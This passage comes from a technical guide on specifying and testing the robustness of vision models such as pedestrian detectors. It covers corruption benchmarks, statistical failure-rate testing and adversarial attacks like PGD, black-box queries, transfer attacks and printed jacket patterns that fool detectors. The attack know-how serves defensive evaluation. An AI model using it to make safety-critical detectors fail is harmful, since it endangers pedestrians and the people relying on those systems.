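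Where a component takes over a person's task, the limits of human vision can also set the range. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the component's either. To find out how large such changes can be, they showed original and altered photographs to about 2,000 people online. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second, and the person decided whether it contained a car. They tested eight kinds of alteration, including frost, blur and noise, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each kind and five judgements per picture.

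Each alteration received a score from 0 to 1 for visual change. Zero means the change is invisible or improves the picture. The score comes from formulas that predict how people perceive image quality, so it is more meaningful here than a distance between pixel values. The human limit is the score at which people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For frost, the limit was 0.84 when performance meant giving the correct answer, and 0.91 when it meant giving the same answer as on the original photograph, right or wrong. A tester without correct labels can still use the second measure, because it only compares two answers.

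Hu and colleagues then required that a model be at least as accurate on altered images within the human limit as on the originals. They tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirement with 95 per cent confidence. But a classifier could fail this test even if its accuracy fell only slightly. When they added noise, the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A model passes only if the estimated fall plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less, and for ResNet50 the total was 1.45. With that standard deviation, ResNet50 would have had to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals to pass. It would have passed a requirement that allowed a fall of two points.

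The results are more worrying on a second set of photographs, with much lower resolution, where the models' accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 8 percentage points. When the researchers compressed the images, one model ranked second out of seven for keeping its accuracy, but last for giving the same answers as it had before compression.

The human limits also don't transfer from one set of images to another. The limit for frost was 0.84 on the ordinary photographs but 0.61 on the low-resolution ones. A carmaker would therefore have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera, and with its own task in place of the question "car or no car?". Human vision is also only a minimum standard. People crash in fog because they can't see, so a car that drives in such fog needs a detector that works even when people can't recognise what is ahead.

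### Changes that alter the right answer

A stability requirement assumes that the correct output stays the same throughout the range. A photograph of a car still shows a car after a 5-degree rotation, but a "straight ahead" arrow rotated by 90 degrees becomes a turn arrow. Blur can erase a small tumour from a scan, and a requirement that still counts "tumour" as the correct label then rewards a model for guessing. ISO/IEC therefore recommends stability requirements only where engineers already know that the answer should be similar across the domain.

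If a perturbation changes the right answer in a predictable way, the requirement can describe the change. For example, if the whole picture shifts ten pixels to the left, the box around a pedestrian should shift with it. If the perturbation destroys the information, the acceptable output could be "image unusable, repeat the scan". The team then has to limit how often the model may give this output, because otherwise a model that rejects every scan would pass.

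The human limits from Hu and colleagues only reduce this problem, because they are averages over many pictures. Frost with a score of 0.8 may hide a small car in the distance while leaving a large one in the foreground obvious. For a safety requirement, someone should check the pictures near the limit and remove those in which nobody could find the car.

### Rain at night

The ranges in a requirement can also interact. A detector might work in rain at noon and on a dry road after dark, but fail when wet asphalt reflects headlights. Hu and colleagues tested one alteration at a time, so their limits don't cover such combinations. AMLAS requires evidence for the relevant combinations as well as for each condition separately.

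Testing five conditions at five levels each takes 25 tests if a team varies one condition at a time, but 3,125 if it tests every combination. Twenty-five carefully chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of levels once, so the heaviest rain and the deepest darkness would appear together. With only one scene per pair, though, the team learns little about how often the detector fails, and it could still miss a failure that occurs only when rain, darkness and a dirty lens are combined.

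The limits can also depend on each other. A requirement might cover rain of up to 10 mm per hour in daylight but only 3 mm per hour at night. Two separate ranges for rain and light would overstate what the detector can do, because together they would include the heaviest rain on the darkest night. With dependent limits, the car also has to detect when the combination of rain and darkness is outside the limits and slow down, even if neither would be a problem alone.

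### Conditions that no formula describes

Changes in rotation and brightness have simple formulas, but no formula describes every image that rain could produce. Hawkins and colleagues warn that proving a network robust to changes of less than 0.06 in each pixel of one image does little to show how it behaves in rain. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is about 15 grey levels, and a raindrop on the lens can easily change a pixel by more.

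Hu and colleagues found 954 relevant entries in a checklist of hazards for computer vision. They collected 50 ways to alter an image from two software libraries and judged 45 of them relevant to safety. They could vary 31 of these smoothly, and when they kept one for each matching checklist entry, eight remained. Most of the hazards therefore seem to have no ready-made formula. The method also can't represent changes over time, such as a wiper crossing the view.

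Teams can simulate a perturbation such as rain with software that adds it to dry images. A pass then applies only to simulated rain until someone compares it with recordings of real rain. Teams can also define the perturbation set by a measurement, for instance as all images recorded while a rain gauge on the car reads between 2 and 10 mm per hour. The tester can then decide whether an image belongs to the set without a formula for generating one. But nobody can prove anything about all the images in the set, so the requirement has to set a maximum failure rate and rely on sampling.

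### What published requirements leave out

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) surveys the research on writing such requirements and finds large gaps. Researchers have no agreed formal definition of robustness, and many consider only image noise or attacks, ignoring the conditions in which the system works. Missing a speed-limit sign matters more on a busy motorway than on an empty one, but a requirement for "95 per cent of signs" treats both misses alike. The usual metrics, such as recall, also don't translate directly into safe or unsafe operation. The survey doesn't count how many published requirements have each gap, so it doesn't show which is the most common.

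The object that a component must detect may lack a definition. Shahbeigi and Hawkins call "pedestrian" an inherently unspecifiable concept, and the people who label the data have to decide doubtful cases, such as a child on a scooter or a man getting out of a car. In one experiment they cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and matched their earlier labels only 81 per cent of the time. Pedestrians are probably easier to label than web pages, but a 99 per cent threshold means little if 2 per cent of the labels are wrong. A requirement therefore also needs labelling rules for doubtful cases.

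The survey also found few practical ways to trace a component's requirement back to the hazard, particularly after developers retrain the model. Hawkins, who co-wrote AMLAS, and Shahbeigi acknowledge that AMLAS gives no detailed method for structuring these requirements or judging whether they are sufficient. They suggest "satisfaction arguments", which are written explanations of how a design meets each requirement. For the crossing, developers would have to explain why an accuracy of 0.93 is enough to stop a car from hitting someone. AMLAS requires teams to justify such steps, but its example gives no reason for the figure.

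## How is robustness to random disturbances measured?

To measure robustness to random disturbances, testers subject a component's inputs to disturbances it will meet in use, measure how much worse it performs, and compare the result with a limit set beforehand. ISO/IEC 24029-3, the draft third part of the series on neural networks, describes how to do this with statistical methods. The vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, but ISO/IEC still listed it as under development on 10 June, so its wording may change.

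### The procedure

The team first lists the disturbances. In its draft of 8 December 2025, ISO/IEC recommends starting from the intended domain, for instance by dividing a car's surroundings into weather, light and road conditions. The team can add to the list later, after failures in the field. The disturbances depend largely on the sensor. *RobustMedSAM* (2026), which tests software that outlines structures in medical images, adds speckle to ultrasound, motion artefacts to CT scans and motion blur to endoscopy.

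Next, the team chooses how severe each disturbance should be. The steps between numbered levels can be very uneven. *RESBev* (2026), a paper on car cameras, darkens images by multiplying their brightness by 0.85 at level 1, 0.325 at level 2 and 0.3 at level 3. Brightness therefore falls by more than half from level 1 to level 2, but by only 8 per cent from level 2 to level 3.

The team also needs a threshold. ISO/IEC does not specify a number, but requires the organisation to set and justify one before the assessment. A team that sets no threshold at the start of the project must set one during development, taking into account the model's baseline performance. The team can then easily choose a threshold the model already meets, unless it derives the threshold from the hazard.

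The team then applies each disturbance separately, where possible, and in meaningful combinations. A single cause can affect several sensors. Fog blurs a camera's picture and weakens the signal of LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) therefore simulates fog in both sensors at once. If a test put fog only in the camera's picture, the detector could compensate by using clear LiDAR data, which it would not have in real fog.

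Finally, the team compares the result with the threshold. ISO/IEC describes three measures that can decide whether a component passes, shown here with invented examples:

| Measure | What the team calculates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Performance on clean data minus performance on disturbed data | A detector finds 97 per cent of pedestrians in dry weather and 96 per cent in rain, a drop of one point |
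| Failure rate of a targeted test | Share of test cases in which the output breaks a stated rule | A 5-degree rotation changes the label of 12 pictures out of 4,000, or 0.3 per cent |
| Probability of violation | Estimated chance that a randomly disturbed input breaks the rule | One in ten million under simulated sensor noise |

After deployment, the team has to repeat the assessment regularly on data from actual use, with the same thresholds.

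The draft's pass rule for a performance drop doesn't account for chance. Suppose a team photographs 1,000 pedestrians in dry weather and adds artificial rain to copies of the pictures. The detector finds 970 pedestrians in the originals and 960 in the copies, where it misses 30 it had found and finds 20 it had missed. The drop is one percentage point, which passes a threshold of two points. But 50 results changed, so the standard error is √50/1,000, or about 0.7 points. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the drop is 1 + 1.645 × 0.7, or about 2.2 points, so the team can't rule out a drop larger than the threshold.

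The 20 gains also matter. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models that answer questions about pictures and found that mild damage to a picture sometimes raised accuracy because wrong answers flipped to right ones, even as the models' answers became less stable. A test report should therefore give gains and losses separately.

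ISO/IEC allows two other methods only for comparing models. One estimates a lower limit on the smallest change that would alter a network's decision, and the other measures how sharply the network's output surface curves. A carmaker could use either method to choose between two detectors, but not to show that a detector is good enough. The estimated limits also call for caution. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that an earlier estimator often gave a "lower limit" larger than a change already known to fool the network.

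### ImageNet-C and its score

The best-known benchmark for natural corruptions is ImageNet-C, introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark tests how a model handles disturbances it hasn't seen.

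Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich scale each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

> corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five severities ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates

Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30, 40, 50, 65 and 80 per cent, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 75, 90 and 95 per cent. The model's rates sum to 265 and AlexNet's to 370, so the model's corruption error for fog is 265/370, or 72 per cent. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet's mCE is 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scored 76.7 in 2019.

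A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each model's error on clean photographs before comparing the models. AlexNet's clean error was 43.5 per cent and ResNet-50's was 23.9 per cent. If the model in our example has the same clean error as ResNet-50, its relative score is (265 − 5 × 23.9) ÷ (370 − 5 × 43.5), or 95 per cent. It makes far fewer errors in fog than AlexNet, but its accuracy drops almost as much from clean photographs to foggy ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks, where relative robustness hardly changed between AlexNet and ResNet. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from better performance on clean photographs.

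The mean corruption error (mCE) can't replace a failure rate in a safety requirement because it weights all 15 corruptions equally. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, define corruption robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent models are much more accurate, but their accuracy on clean photographs is still a poor guide to their robustness. *DINOv3* (2025) compares its own image model with others by training a simple classifier on each model's output. SigLIP 2 correctly labelled 89.1 per cent of clean photographs, slightly more than DINOv3's 88.4 per cent. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, SigLIP 2 scored 30.0 and DINOv3 scored 19.6. These scores may not be comparable with the 2019 figures, which are scaled to AlexNet.

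Cars and portable scanners may only be able to run compact models, which can still do badly on corrupted images. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests small models that save computation by discarding part of the image data during processing. On two newer sets of corruptions, ImageNet-C-bar and ImageNet-3DCC, their average accuracy at the highest severity was between 41 and 51 per cent. Accuracy varied widely with the type of corruption. One model was right about 67 per cent of the time under one type of noise, but only 16 per cent when bit errors damaged the picture.

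Such results depend strongly on the severity chosen. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. Other researchers use only level 3 because they consider level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. A supplier could make the same model look good or bad by choosing the level, so a requirement should state severities in physical units, such as millimetres of rain per hour.

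How bad a picture looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much a disturbance will reduce a model's accuracy, so testing only the worst-looking pictures can miss some of the most damaging disturbances. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 models that answer questions about pictures, using 133 kinds and levels of disturbance. On a test of general visual questions, severe darkening reduced average accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur reduced it by 8.1. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resampling or warping the picture.

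Saxena and colleagues also tested the models without the pictures. One model answered 88.4 per cent of the general questions correctly with the picture and about 40 per cent without it. Its largest drop, 33.9 points, was therefore 70 per cent of the accuracy the picture had added. On a harder, professional-level test, another model scored 31.5 per cent with the pictures and about 24 per cent without them. It had little accuracy to lose because it hardly used the pictures. A model that reads both a scan and a patient's notes could likewise seem robust because it hardly uses the scan, so a hospital should also test it with the scan removed.

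### How many trials are enough?

The draft doesn't specify how many trials a test needs. If a component fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a team needs 2,995 trials without a failure. For one in a billion it needs about three billion, which at ten frames per second is nine and a half years of continuous video. Each failure raises the number:

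| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3.0 billion |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 4.7 billion |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 6.3 billion |

A test that allows no failures rejects many good components. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 trials, a detector that fails on average once in 2,000 has half the permitted failure rate, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To pass 95 per cent of the time, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58,000.

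Repeating a failed test with new recordings gives a detector another chance to pass by luck. A detector with a failure rate of exactly one in a thousand has a 5 per cent chance of passing each attempt, but a 40 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The team therefore has to set the number of attempts in advance, as well as the number of trials.

### When the arithmetic fails

The formula assumes the trials are independent, but video frames are not. At ten frames per second, 2,995 frames last five minutes, and the car might pass 20 pedestrians in that time. If each pedestrian counts as one trial, the upper limit on the failure rate is 14 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

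Counting each person as one trial is slightly too strict, because a second frame of the same person adds some information. A common approximation for the number of independent trials is the number of frames divided by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames per person and r is the correlation between them. With 150 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,995 frames are equivalent to about 40 independent trials. Even with a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 190.

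The trials also have to represent actual use. Suppose 2 per cent of a car's encounters with pedestrians happen in rain at night, when the detector misses one person in ten, and it never misses anyone in other conditions. Its overall miss rate is one in 500, but no number of daylight recordings would reveal a miss. A representative sample of 2,995 encounters would include about 60 in rain at night. If the detector happened to find all 60 people, the upper limit on its miss rate in rain at night would still be about 5 per cent.

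ISO/IEC therefore requires a separate evaluation, with its own threshold, for each part of the domain. A team testing 25 combinations of weather and light would need about 75,000 encounters in total, without a failure, to show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand for every combination.

Few teams can record that many real encounters, and many simulate them instead. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested how well simulation works for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It compared each network's performance on artificially damaged pictures with its performance on photographs taken in real bad weather or at night. A correlation of 1 would mean that the artificial results perfectly predicted the differences between networks.

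| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute on average, though not for every condition. Their results support using the average to compare models, but not using artificial fog to check whether a model meets a threshold, since artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Even a high correlation wouldn't be enough to check a threshold, because a simulation could rank ten detectors perfectly and still show only half the failures that each would have on the road.

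### Finding rare failures faster

When failures are too rare for ordinary sampling, multilevel splitting can estimate their probability by breaking one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The technique dates from 1951, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. It needs a score that shows how close each input is to causing a failure. For a classifier, the score can be the strength of the strongest wrong label minus the strength of the right one, so that zero or more means failure. The method then works as follows:

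1. Draw 10,000 disturbed inputs at random and calculate the score of each.
2. Keep the tenth that came closest to failure. The lowest score among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy these inputs until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level.
4. Repeat with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.
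5. Multiply together the fractions kept in each round.

If nine rounds each keep one tenth, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. With the 1,000 steps per copy that Webb and colleagues used, this estimate takes 80 to 90 million runs of the network, while ordinary sampling needs about three billion runs to show that the rate is below that level.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and 328 could not. Ordinary sampling, with ten billion samples per property, missed eight of the 172. Multilevel splitting found violations of all of them, usually in about three seconds per property, compared with three minutes for ordinary sampling. It also agreed with ordinary sampling on an image network with about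 two million parameters, where failures were common enough to compare the two methods.

The method can't prove that failures are impossible. It stops when the estimate falls below a minimum chosen by the user, so a result of zero means only that failures are rarer than that minimum. ISO/IEC describes such statistical methods as not sound, because they can accept a false property. The method also needs disturbances that a computer can change in small steps, such as simulated noise, so it can't work directly on a folder of rain recordings. The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution, so a rate of one in a billion under one noise formula is weak evidence about a camera whose noise follows a different pattern.

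Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, propose another way to estimate the probability of failure. They first calculate regions that contain all the violations and some harmless inputs. They then use importance sampling, drawing more samples from those regions and correcting the estimate for the imbalance. Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling because it works poorly when the input has many values, as images do.

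### Testing without labels

Measuring a drop in accuracy requires someone to label the correct answers. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing two outputs from the same component. The tester changes an input in a known way and states how this should affect the output. In ISO/IEC's examples from language software, a typing error shouldn't change the result, and adding a positive phrase to a review shouldn't make the software rate it as much less positive. A bank could check that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the credit score.

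*On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (2024) uses this kind of comparison for LiDAR. The test adds or removes a percentage of the laser points on an obstacle, to imitate a change in the obstacle's colour, and compares the detector's results before and after. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-P is a similar test for images. It uses sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes slightly, such as by sliding one pixel at a time, and counts how often the network's label changes.

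Because these tests need no labels, a carmaker could run them on every recording its fleet collects. It would still need a labelled sample, because a detector can give the same wrong answer with and without the disturbance.

### A low failure rate and the worst case

Some of this research uses "worst case" for something much weaker than an attack. The "worst-case drop" in *VLM-RobustBench* is the largest average drop among the 133 settings. Agnihotri and colleagues average performance over all the pictures for each of 15 corruptions, then take the lowest average. Both figures help identify the condition a model handles worst, but neither comes from searching for the most damaging version of a particular picture.

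The linear model discussed earlier had an error close to the original input even when its failure rate under noise was one in a billion. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may also miss failures that an attacker could find. Randomized smoothing can turn results under noise into a guarantee, but the guarantee applies to a new classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input. Without that vote, a detector that passes three billion noise trials may still fail on an image chosen by an attacker.

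## How do testers search for worst-case inputs?

Testers use attacks to look for worst-case inputs. An attack is a procedure that searches a perturbation set for an input that makes the model fail. One such input is enough to show that a model breaks a requirement of the form "for every change up to ε", but a search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret.

### Describing the attacker

A tester first has to state what the imagined attacker wants, knows and can do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a vocabulary for this in its voluntary guidance AI 100-2. There Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They call an attack that alters the input to a finished model an *evasion attack*. The full description of the attacker is a *threat model*, shown here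 for a pedestrian detector with invented details:

| Part | What the tester decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong output (untargeted) or a particular one (targeted) | The detector reports no person |
| Knowledge | Everything about the model (white-box), almost nothing (black-box) or something in between (gray-box) | The attacker knows the network's design but not its weights |
| Access | Whether the attacker can alter the image data or only the scene, and can send the model queries | The attacker can alter the scene, and owns a car of the same type to experiment on |
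| Permitted changes | The perturbation set | Any printed pattern of up to 20 by 20 centimetres on a jacket |

Few real attackers have white-box knowledge. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the main reason to assume it is to test a system against the worst case. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that a convincing threat model should let the attacker query the model and know at least its design and training algorithm. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. If an attack takes ten seconds on one model and one second on another, but succeeds equally often on both, the first model is no more robust than the second.

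### Following the gradient

With white-box access, a tester can calculate how the model's error responds to each input value. The error measure, J, is called the loss, and it rises as the output gets worse. Its gradient, ∇J, is a list of slopes, one for each input value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to turn the panda into a gibbon, takes one step of size ε in the direction that raises the loss:

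> x′ = x + ε × sign(∇J)

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves by exactly ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed to be fast and doesn't look for the smallest damaging change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each:

> next x = Π(x + α × sign(∇J))

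Π is the projection. If a step takes a value outside the permitted range, Π moves it back to the nearest limit.

A toy detector shows why the repetition matters. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are brightness values between 0 and 10, and it reports a pedestrian when this score is above zero:

> score = x₂ × (x₁ − 5) + 5

The original input is x₁ = 6 and x₂ = 4, and the attacker may change each value by up to 3. The loss is minus the score, so raising the loss means lowering the score. At the original input, the score's slope is 4 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. These slopes are positive, so both methods start by lowering x₁ and x₂.

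| | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| FGSM, one step of 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PGD, first step of 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| PGD, second step of 2, before projection | 2 | 4 | −7 |
| PGD, second step, after projection | 3 | 4 | −3 |

The detector still reports a pedestrian, so FGSM has failed. But after PGD's first step, x₁ is below 5 and the slope for x₂ has become negative, so PGD now raises x₂. The second step takes x₁ to 2, outside the permitted range of 3 to 9, and the projection returns it to 3. The score is still below zero, so the detector misses the pedestrian.

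Random guessing would also work on this detector, which has only two input variables, because about 11 per cent of the permitted inputs fool it. Random guessing is far less effective on a photograph, which has thousands of input variables.

PGD can get stuck at an input where every small step lowers the loss, even though another input has a higher loss. Testers therefore run it several times from random starting points within the perturbation set. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which established PGD as the standard attack, found that restarted runs often reached similar losses. This is reassuring about the networks it examined, but runs can also reach similar losses because they all have the same weakness.

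### Searching without the gradient

A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. If these include a confidence score, the attacker can estimate the slopes by changing one input value slightly and measuring the change in the score. Raising x₁ in the toy detector from 6 to 6.1 raises the score from 9 to 9.4, so the slope is 0.4/0.1, or 4. Doing this for every value in a photograph would take more than 150,000 queries per step, so practical methods change many values together or search at random.

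If the model returns only a label, the attacker can start from an image that the model already mislabels and move it towards the original image, rejecting every move that restores the correct label. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. It is much easier to send that many queries to an online service than to drive past a camera for each one.

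Attackers can also work without querying the target by building a substitute model, using full knowledge of it to create altered images, and then using those images on the target. Such transfer attacks work because the same altered image often fools several networks, as Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that attributes a transfer's success to how vulnerable the target is and how complex the substitute is. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

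### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. Testing with an attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might find failures that the first one missed.

The measured accuracy of a network under attack can depend heavily on the loss used in the search. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 81.3 per cent of the clean photographs correctly. An improved version of PGD reduced its accuracy only to 79.7 per cent, which made the network look almost immune. The same procedure with a different loss reduced its accuracy to 41.2 per cent.

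The first search failed because it measured error with the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. When that probability is extremely close to 1, the slopes are so small that the computer rounds them to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Dividing all the network's raw scores by the same constant makes the slopes usable again without changing any predicted label. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the gap between the right label's score and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores multiplies both gaps by the same factor, so this loss stays the same.

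A mathematical proof gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper limit, so a tester who has both can see how much uncertainty is left. For one network that reads handwritten digits, a proof guaranteed a robust accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent, and Croce and Hein's attacks reduced it to 93.96 per cent, so the true figure on those digits must lie between the two. The network's developers had reported 96.38 per cent, which the attacks showed to be too high.

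### Defences that hid their gradients

Many defences have appeared strong because they made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the model's errors. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences without mathematical guarantees that had been accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, while keeping to the limits each defence's designers had set on the attacker.

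One defence replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of zeros and ones, like the marks on a thermometer. A small change in brightness usually alters none of the digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Combined with training on adversarial examples, the defence seemed to keep 80 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 0.031 (about 8 grey levels). Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but calculated the gradient as if the digits changed smoothly. Accuracy fell to 30 per cent, while a network trained on adversarial examples without the thermometer code kept 47 per cent. The defence had made the network easier to fool because its developers had trained it against a weak attack.

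Another defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers considered an attack on many random settings at once "computationally impossible", and their own strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8 per cent. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero by averaging the gradient over many random settings.

They also list signs that a search has gone wrong:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a repeated one.
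- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Random guessing finds failures that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes doesn't bring the success rate to 100 per cent, although an attacker could then replace the picture entirely.

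The thermometer defence's developers had already published such a sign. In their tests, images transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67 per cent, while their direct white-box attack reduced it only to 80 per cent. These checks take little effort, but passing them doesn't prove that a search was strong. Athalye and colleagues warn that their list may not cover every case.

Testers use an *adaptive attack*, which they design after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works. By 2020 many researchers were attempting these, but often not well enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

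### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to automate as much of the search as possible. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that use different losses, and both start with steps of 2ε and halve them when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label, and the fourth is a black-box random search that uses up to 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an input as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds.

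AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 published models, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of the developers' figure, which they had obtained with an attack using 180 restarts of 200 steps each. A carefully tuned attack can therefore do as well as AutoAttack, but most developers hadn't run one.

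*RobustBench* (2020) is a public benchmark that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2022 it covered more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also gives the best known accuracy figure for each model, which may come from an evaluation other than AutoAttack.

Because AutoAttack always uses the same four attacks, developers can, even unintentionally, build a defence that resists only those four. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* proposes software that chooses a suitable combination of attacks automatically. This widens the search, but the software still selects from attacks that people have already invented. Croce and Hein claim only that AutoAttack should be the minimum test for a new defence, which is compatible with Tramèr's conclusion.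 An assessor can use AutoAttack to reject weak models, but a model that survives must still be tested with an adaptive attack.

More recent criticism concerns what the benchmarks measure. *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that RobustBench lists only models built to be robust, so readers can't see how much ordinary accuracy those models have lost. It adds conventional models for comparison and finds that the accuracy gap has narrowed but is still substantial. Meyers concludes from his experiments that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real attacks. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results from different papers are routinely impossible to compare, and recommend plotting accuracy and robustness together. The basic search method has changed much less. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard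 benchmark attack.

The leaderboard also covers only small changes to pixel values in photographs, so a high rank is almost no evidence that a car's detector will recognise a person in a patterned jacket.

### From pixels to objects

A physical attack changes an object in front of the camera, whereas the attacks described so far change the image data directly. Vassilev and colleagues note that a physical attack has to work despite distortions from factors such as viewing distance, angle, lighting and the limits of the camera. Detectors are also harder to fool than classifiers, because they examine many overlapping boxes of different sizes and the attack has to succeed in every box containing the object. However, a physical attacker can often make large, visible changes. In one early example, printed spectacle frames misled face recognition.

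A method called *expectation over transformation* searches for a change that works under many viewing conditions. Instead of raising the loss for one image, the tester raises its average over a set of transformations T:

> maximise the average of J(t(x′)) over transformations t drawn from T

Each t represents one way of viewing the object, such as from 20 metres away at dusk. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the tester can draw a few dozen random views, average their gradients and take a step. The same calculation defeated the defence that used random resizing.

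Suppose a detector gives a pedestrian a score of 9 and reports anyone who scores above zero. Pattern A on the person's jacket lowers the score by 12 from straight ahead but by only 1 from the side. Pattern B lowers it by 10 from both directions. A tester who optimises only for the front view would choose A, but the detector would still report the pedestrian from the side. A tester using expectation over transformation would compare the average reduction across views. If both views are equally likely, the average is 6.5 for A and 10 for B, so the tester would choose B.

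The result depends on T. If the simulated views leave out rain or motion blur, the chosen pattern may fail on a real road, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the detector is safe. Averaging can also hide a pattern that works at only one distance, which is dangerous if the car must start braking at that distance. Testers should therefore report success rates by distance and angle, and print the most successful patterns and try them in front of the real camera.

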